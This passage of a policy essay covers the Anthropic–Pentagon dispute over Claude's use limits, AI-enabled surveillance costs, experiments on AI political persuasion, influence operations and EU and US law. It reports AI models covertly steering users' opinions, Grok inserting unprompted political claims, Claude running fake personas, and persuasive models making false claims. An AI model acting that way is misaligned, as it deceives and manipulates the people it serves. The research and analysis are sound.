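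Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic at all (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels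 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can remove the chief executive of a software company. If Anthropic may decide which lawful operations its product supports, so may every other supplier, and their decisions may conflict. The D.C. Circuit majority took this view. It accepted that the new technology carries risks in both directions and held that the president and the defence secretary must balance them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

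The limits also pose a practical danger, because officers who plan an operation around a model need to know beforehand what it will do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. That would be unworkable in a fight. The limits are also vague in borderline cases. Officers tracking a foreign network with thousands of American contacts might not know whether this counts as mass surveillance, and might avoid a lawful and useful search to be safe.

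Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this point without denying Anthropic's right to criticise the government or turn down its business. Thayer objects to a supplier staying in a critical role while keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is allied with the Trump administration, and Thayer supported the Pentagon in the appeal.

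A lawful-use clause would only partly solve this problem, however, because Claude's training leads it to decline some tasks whatever the contract allows. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency on a suitable version, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The Pentagon would still need to test a model on its own tasks before relying on it.

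The evidence that Anthropic interfered in operations is also weak. The dispute over an operation abroad began with a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Amodei then confirmed to the Pentagon, before the government took any of its measures, that the company did not object to the use of its technology in that operation.

### The case for Anthropic

A company can normally decide what it sells. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying another model, and it repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, as Lin's ruling expressly allows. Instead, it imposed a label that Anthropic expected to cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the courts let all the measures stand.

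Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, so it can limit how the military uses Claude without trying to run the military, just as an aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed without trying to run the air force. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where the concern is reliability, but less well for surveillance, because a more accurate model would make a surveillance programme more powerful.

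Anthropic's better argument on surveillance is that the law lags behind the technology. Once analysis is cheap, existing law permits surveillance programmes that no legislator considered. A seller can respond in weeks, while Congress may take years.

Arguably, Congress should update the law. Anthropic's limit could at best have been a weak, temporary measure. Anthropic cannot view prompts or switch off a model, which helped it in Lin's court but also means that it could not have enforced its ban on surveillance.

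Contractual limits could still have some effect. Officials may hesitate to break a written term, and an agency lawyer can cite it. A breach would also give Anthropic grounds to end the contract and give an inspector general a specific violation to investigate. Putting these terms in a statute would also let courts enforce them and would bind every supplier.

### What "mass domestic surveillance" leaves out

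American law already restricts the government from listening to its citizens' calls, which is what the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" suggests. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance" mainly as intercepting communications and installing monitoring devices. An agency that buys phone location records does neither, so its lawyers may say that it has not conducted surveillance.

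The data reaches the agency in several steps:

1. An app asks for a phone's location, for example to give a weather forecast, or a website records which pages someone visits.
2. The app or an advertising network passes the record to a data broker.
3. The broker combines records from many sources and sells access to them.
4. A government agency buys the access, either directly or through a contractor.

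Agencies maintain that the Supreme Court's rulings on phone-location history, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie*, do not apply when they buy the data. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it mostly does not cover data brokers, which barely existed in their present form when Congress passed it.

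The Pentagon's own agencies have bought data about Americans. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone-location data covering Americans and did not think it needed a warrant. It kept the American records separately, and its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search them. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States. Such records show which computers connected to each other, which can reveal the websites someone visits, but they do not include the content of the traffic.

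These purchases matter more when an agency has a language model. Five searches in two and a half years suggests that people used the data sparingly. A model could read every record every day, and the purchase would be just as lawful. In his 26 February statement, Amodei cited the purchase of records of people's movements, browsing and associations as an example of what current law allows.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's limit would cover the analysis of commercially acquired location records. Analysing millions of Americans' records is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, but an agency could call it a search for foreign agents or run it on one city at a time. OpenAI's amended wording is clearer because it mentions commercially acquired information.

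### Bills that would close the route

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records, including location data, from brokers when the agencies would need a court order to demand those records from a phone or internet company. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, first introduced in 2023, would limit data purchases and require a warrant to search intelligence databases for Americans' messages.

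Both bills regulate how the government gets the data, so they would apply whether an agency planned to use Claude, an open-weight model or a spreadsheet. Enforcement would not depend on proving an analyst's purpose from prompts, and an agency could not escape the rules by switching suppliers.

Security officials object that only American agencies would need a court's permission to buy the data, while foreign governments and private companies could still buy it without one. This objection gives some support to regulating data brokers as well. But a foreign company cannot arrest an American or put someone on a domestic watchlist, which is a reason to hold the government to a stricter rule.

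A ban on buying data would also leave agencies with other sources of information. They already hold large databases, and a government department may share records it collected for taxes or benefits. A contractor might keep the raw data and sell an agency only its conclusions, as in the earlier example of the finished list of names. To prevent this, a law would have to cover purchased analysis as well as purchased records.

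### What it would cost to read everyone's data

A rough calculation shows how far labour costs have stopped protecting people from mass surveillance. Suppose an agency wants to read 20,000 tokens a day about each of 100,000 people, or 2 billion tokens a day in total. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so each person's daily file has about 15,000 words of messages, browsing records and locations.

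Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Thees and colleagues used to unmask location trails, came out in February 2026 at a list price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, reading the files would cost $6,000 a day, and writing a 200-token note on each person would add $300. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 launched at a third of Sonnet's prices.

At 250 words a minute, a person needs an hour to read each file, so reading the whole group's files takes 100,000 hours a day. If an analyst works 1,800 hours a year, the agency needs about 20,000 analysts. The comparison assumes that each analyst costs $100,000 a year.

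| | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per person watched, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $2,100 | $770,000 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $6,300 | $2.3 million | $23 |
| Human analysts | $5.6 million | $2 billion | $20,000 |

The analysts would cost nearly 900 times as much as the more expensive model. If the 1,500 agents in the US Army's Vietnam-era programme had done nothing but read for eight hours a day, they could have finished 12,000 such files daily.

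At Haiku's price, reading a file of this size every day on each of about 340 million Americans would cost $2.6 billion a year. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could afford such a programme, although difficulty getting the data might prevent it.

The figures leave out the cost of buying and storing the data and the extra cost of running models on classified networks. They also assume that a model's reading is as useful as a person's. If the model wrongly flagged only one file in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them would keep about six people busy every day of the week. An agency could easily afford that, but it could also skip the checks to save money and leave the wrongly flagged names on the list.

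### Limits that protect only Americans

Anthropic's surveillance limit covers Americans, and OpenAI's covers "U.S. persons and nationals". In intelligence law, a US person is roughly a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation. OpenAI's limit may therefore not cover a student on a visa or an immigrant without legal status, even if they live in the United States. Neither limit covers foreigners abroad, so an agency could run the programme priced above on 100,000 of them in Lagos or Berlin without breaking Anthropic's rule.

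Defenders of the distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance argue that foreign intelligence agencies exist to spy on foreigners, and that this spying can reveal an attack or a hostile army's plans. A government could also use its own citizens' secrets to win an election, so domestic surveillance can weaken the democratic controls on the government.

This explains why a country might want stricter rules at home, but it doesn't justify having no comparable limit abroad. A wrong entry in an American database can cause a foreigner serious harm, including a missile strike, and the foreigner cannot vote for the officials responsible. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, protects everyone from arbitrary interference with privacy, although the US government has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its own territory.

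Anthropic's ordinary usage policy does not make this distinction, and the company has enforced it to protect Uyghurs in Syria and opposition figures in Iran. A rule for government customers could keep some of that protection and still allow espionage, for example by forbidding bulk profiling of people with no suspected link to a foreign government, an armed group or a serious crime. Anthropic could check compliance no better abroad than at home, so this rule would also need an overseer with access to the agency's records.

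## Political operations: persuasion in and out of the frameworks

None of the three company frameworks covers surveillance, but OpenAI's framework used to cover persuasion. From December 2023, OpenAI rated how persuasive a model was before releasing it. In April 2025 it stopped doing this and relied instead on its rules for customers and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI thus switched from a capability trigger to use triggers for the same risk.

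### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model by comparing its output with what people can produce. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a long one-to-one conversation, and OpenAI worried that a model could make it almost free.

| Level | What the model can do | Consequence, if safeguards did not lower the level |
|---|---|---|
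| Low | Match a low-quality article | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Match typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a talk with an ordinary person | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | OpenAI stops developing it |

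The category had some practical effect. In February 2025 OpenAI offered the model behind its "deep research" tool in ChatGPT but kept it out of its API, which other companies use to build on its models, while the company reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

The High level was hard to test, however. A tester can compare a model's essay with an op-ed, but not with a political movement. National leaders and famous campaigners change minds partly through office, reputation and access to television, and a model in a laboratory has none of these.

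OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the change. The new version did not keep persuasion even as a "Research Category", the label for possible dangers that OpenAI still studies. OpenAI found that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its support for state bills on labelling AI content and its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. Such labels help against fake pictures but do little about a persuasive conversation, in which the reader may already know that a machine is writing.

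*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several think tanks, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states.

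An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision anonymously, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a weapon. Radsch's objection partly supports this view, because testers cannot know before release whether the audience will be children or people living under a dictatorship.

OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy is harder to defend for persuasion. A society can recover from many mistakes if people notice and complain, but people a model has persuaded see no reason to do so.

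### How the risk came back

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", which the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as a systemic risk and defines to include influence operations and election interference. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI (2026) says that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

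OpenAI's new framework describes three capability tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring models after release may suit this risk better than testing them beforehand. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, so without tiers for manipulation, no test score can show that a model is too manipulative to release.

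Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Google calls the threshold exploratory and limits it to high-stakes settings. It recommends the same protection against theft as for its weapons threshold, and argues against costlier measures because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

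Google's wording covers changes in beliefs and behaviour that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". This includes a chatbot talking to a voter, but it does not clearly cover a model that writes posts for fake accounts, because the people who read those posts never interact with the model.

Google has shown that a developer can at least test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change what people believe and do. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations.

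### What makes a model persuasive

A capability threshold works best if the danger grows with the model's general ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this for political persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no such conversation.

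| Change to the model | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that selects the most persuasive reply (open-weight Llama models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reply selector uses a second model that the researchers trained to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the main model writes at least 12 possible replies, and the software sends the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9 for Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that the operators of the Qianyue surveillance tool used. The result matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

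Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the developers' safeguards. The experiment only partly supports this, because the selector was a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations through OpenAI's service. Someone without access to a commercial model would need a substitute.

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but they were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

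Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give more weight to capability. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they tested how persuasive seven commercial models were on the minimum wage and on college fees for immigrants without legal status. On college fees, a conversation with a model raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The comparison favours the models because they typically wrote more than 600 words. Chen and colleagues attribute the models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general ability.

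Their own ranking weakens that explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least, although Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge. The instruction to use information also affected models differently, and it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

A model's willingness to persuade depends on its training too. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like joining a terrorist group, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusals offer no protection against persuasion on ordinary political topics. Every model in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues argued its assigned side in every conversation.

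### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, the best of whom could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

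| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. A higher share of false claims barely affected whether participants thought their partner had lied.

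In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

All of these contests took place in writing, which puts canvassers at a disadvantage because they normally work face to face. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the political issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

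### When nobody asked for the conversation

Such persuasion studies pay participants to discuss politics with a chatbot, but most people with a chatbot on their phone use it for other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks.

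After four weeks, the researchers randomly split the users into two groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot. Eight weeks later, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

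The open conversation raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument raised it by 1 point, which is too uncertain an estimate to rule out no effect. A finer measure of opinion detected a small change.

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Even among users who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

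Elections also come up rarely in real use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. But on a service with many millions of users, even those shares amount to a lot of conversations.

### Whether a threshold could work

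Persuasiveness rises with general capability, but the link is too loose for training compute to serve as a trigger. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's retuning of GPT-4o increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute was estimated to. A developer would have to measure persuasion directly, repeat the measurement after each significant change in training, and test the model with the instructions and reply selectors that a determined customer might add.

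It is also difficult to decide where to set the threshold. A threshold at the level of human experts would already apply to current models, at least in text. Persuasion, like linking records, also has good uses, such as convincing patients to take a vaccine. On OpenAI's old scale, current models are clearly more persuasive than a conversation with an ordinary person. It is still impossible to say whether they equal a "country-wide change agent", because such a person's influence depends so much on reach.

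A chatbot's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Suppose 5 million people vote in a state. If 30 per cent of them use a chatbot that covertly moves opinion by 1 point, it changes 15,000 votes. If a campaign persuades 1 per cent of the voters to have an open conversation that moves opinion by 21 points, it changes 10,500. The weaker method changes more votes because it reaches 30 times as many people, and a test of the model alone would not measure that reach. Both totals are probably too high for a real election, since voters hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income.

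A capability threshold makes more sense for OpenAI's old Critical level, because persuasion that strong, like help with a pathogen, would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Current models are far from that level. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale. Regular tests would at least show whether that number was rising quickly.

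Neither kind of trigger deals well with a developer that uses its own chatbot for politics. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. A capability test would not have caught this, because the fault was in the chatbot's behavior, not its capabilities. An acceptable-use policy binds the customers, not the company that wrote it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. The auditors would not need access to the company's systems.

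### Two influence operations and their audiences

In August 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian influence operation. The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative American news outlets. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish, which they posted from about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. The material took both sides of the US presidential election. OpenAI found that most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and saw no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media.

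In April 2025, Anthropic described a more automated operation. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients with interests in several countries. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and decided when a persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operator preferred building lasting relationships to going viral.

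Tens of thousands of contacts is a much larger audience than Storm-2035 seems to have had, but it is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. A stranger's reply under a post is closer to the passing remarks in the covert experiment than to a 14-minute debate. The model saved labour in both operations, as it did in the surveillance cases, but the operators still had to find an audience.

These cases are only partly reassuring. Both predate the models in the 2026 experiments, and a careful operation that reached millions might never appear in a company's report. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that increasingly autonomous agents could make deceptive campaigns far cheaper. An operator that can afford thousands of patient conversations may depend less on a post going viral.

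### What the companies let campaigns do

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with broad bans, which in 2024 prohibited customers from using their models for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's terms specifically mentioned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) combined such rules with tests of how the company's models responded to election misuse.

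The two companies have since diverged. OpenAI's October 2025 policy kept the ban on campaigning and lobbying, and also prohibited election interference and efforts to discourage voting. Anthropic narrowed its ban in September 2025. It now allows ordinary political writing and policy research but forbids deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. Google's general policy for generative AI, as of December 2024, prohibits deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes but does not ban campaign work itself.

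A broad ban is hard to enforce. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot for a group supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The chatbot, which imitated Phillips, was public, so OpenAI did not have to search for it. But a campaign worker who asks for "a friendly email about school funding" looks like any other customer. If OpenAI enforced the ban fully, it would also deny help to a school-board candidate with no staff, while a senator could pay professional writers.

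Anthropic's narrower rule focuses on conduct that is harder to defend. It bans targeting, which real campaigns use mainly to decide whom to approach. Most operations lack reach, so the ban can matter even though personal information added little persuasion in the 2025 experiments, where participants were already in the conversation.

Companies have also begun to examine their own models for political bias. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes work to measure and prevent such bias in Claude's answers. This work addresses the risk that a chatbot steers its users politically, which rules for customers cannot address. However, Anthropic designs and scores the test itself, so outsiders would need to repeat it to check the results.

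### American election law

American rules mostly depend on whether a message is deceptive or how it is sent, regardless of how capable the model is. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using an AI-generated voice in a call to their mobile phone.

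The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The FCC's reading of the law also carries less weight since the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the agency's interpretations of this statute. The AI ruling applies only to voices, so it does not cover the written conversations in which models have beaten debaters and canvassers.

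By 2025 more than half of US states had laws against deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of candidates. Many of these laws apply only in the weeks or months before an election, and many allow the content if it is labeled. California went further in 2024, with one law that prohibited people from spreading materially deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an imitation of her voice, challenged both laws in court.

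In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both rules. The rule for people who spread the content violated the First Amendment, which protects much false and satirical speech about politicians. The rule for platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. States can still regulate narrower kinds of deception, but these rulings make broad bans on political falsehoods risky.

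An older California law, in force since 2019, fits persuasive chatbots better. It bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. It would cover fake personas like those Claude operated if they tried to sway Californian voters. A campaign can comply by clearly disclosing that it is using a bot.

The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write special rules for AI. It stated that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology is used. Federal law also bars foreigners from spending money to influence American elections, but that rule has little practical effect on operators in Tehran.

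### The European rules on political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It works through use and user triggers, covering messages from political actors and paid messages designed to influence a vote or a law. Each advertisement must carry a label showing who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether it targets particular people. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising in the three months before a vote.

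Online targeting faces stricter limits. Advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. These rules would stop a party from buying location records to find people who attend a certain church and sending them tailored advertisements, regardless of how it wrote them.

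Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the regulation, which limits lawful campaigns as well as manipulative ones. This affects covert operators less, because they never admitted to being advertisers. Authorities can use the regulation to punish them, but only after someone discovers who paid for the posts. The regulation also excludes opinions expressed in a purely personal capacity, and it was not written for voters who ask a chatbot for advice.

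### What remains lawful

In the United States, a campaign may use a model to write its speeches and emails, produce hundreds of versions of an advertisement, and predict from commercial data which voters might change their minds. The campaign usually does not have to disclose that a model wrote the text. A lobbying firm may use a model to draft thousands of letters for supporters to sign. A developer can probably instruct its own chatbot to favour a policy, since the First Amendment protects companies' political speech.

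There are good reasons to leave much of this unregulated. Persuasion is a normal part of democratic politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap AI could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. A law against overly persuasive speech would also give officials dangerous power over their critics.

The most effective method in the experiments is lawful. A campaign could invite undecided voters to chat with a clearly labelled bot that answers every doubt with a dozen claims, some of them wrong. OpenAI's policy would forbid this, but Anthropic's might allow it if the campaign did not deceive or target anyone. A campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not need either company's permission.

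## The EU AI Act: rules for models beside rules for uses

The EU AI Act contains rules for both models and uses. It regulates general-purpose models mainly according to how much computation went into them, and AI systems (finished products that may contain such a model) according to their purpose. It exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

### The rules for models

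A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for regulators, explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For most models with a free and open-source licence, only the copyright policy and the summary are compulsory.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes it of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based partly on its reach, for example if it has 10,000 registered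 business users in the EU. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, so it no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest.

The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

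- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which is why OpenAI's 2026 compliance document covers a danger that its own framework had dropped.

Surveillance is not one of the four systemic risks that the Code names. The Code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include risks to privacy, risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether any of these is systemic for its model.

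Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which gives developers a further reason to leave surveillance out. Thees and colleagues thought that mid-sized open-weight models could do some of the work of identifying people from location trails, so a developer could plausibly argue that this danger is not specific to its model.

### The rules for uses

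The Act bans a few practices outright. The bans most relevant to surveillance and manipulation have applied since February 2025. They prohibit:

- police use of live facial recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places, except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes
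- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
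- manipulating or deceiving people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

The bans leave out many uses. The ban on inferring political opinions covers only biometric data, such as faces, so a model may still infer them from a list of the meetings someone attended. The ban on predicting crime does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

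The Act permits other sensitive uses but classes them as high-risk. Annex III lists them, including these:

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings |
| Policing | Judging the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk that someone will offend; profiling people during an investigation |
| Migration and borders | Assessing whether a traveller is a security risk; helping to decide visa and asylum applications |
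| Justice | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law |
| Elections | Influencing the result of a vote or how people vote |

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and secure. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies must usually also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

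A supplier can avoid most of these duties if it concludes that its listed system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception never covers systems that profile people, so it should not help the makers of most surveillance tools.

Two newer bans, in force since 2 December 2026, combine the two approaches. They cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a supplier breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system predictably can produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system to produce it.

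Lawmakers could write a similar rule for tools that identify anonymous people. It would be harder to apply, because a filter can usually recognise a sexual image but not the purpose of a list of names.

### How duties pass from the model to the system

When a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system, most of the duties fall on the system's "provider", the company that sells it under its own name. For the detective's search tool described earlier, the provider is the contractor.

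According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company or a user can later become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A police force that sets up a general chatbot to rank suspects might therefore have to meet the provider's duties itself.

What the model's developer must hand over depends on what it sold. If it supplied a model for someone else's high-risk system, the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the system's provider will get. If the developer sold a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a customer turned it into a high-risk system, the Omnibus specifies three things that the developer must provide where relevant:

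- technical documents sufficient to judge whether the system complies
- information about its known limitations and the ways it fails
- access for testing and validation.

A breach of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But a developer does not have to help with a repurposed product if it clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in an acceptable-use policy might be enough. Developers therefore have a reason to forbid high-risk uses in writing, even if they rarely check whether users comply. A police force that ignored the ban would then have to show, without the developer's documents, that its system was safe.

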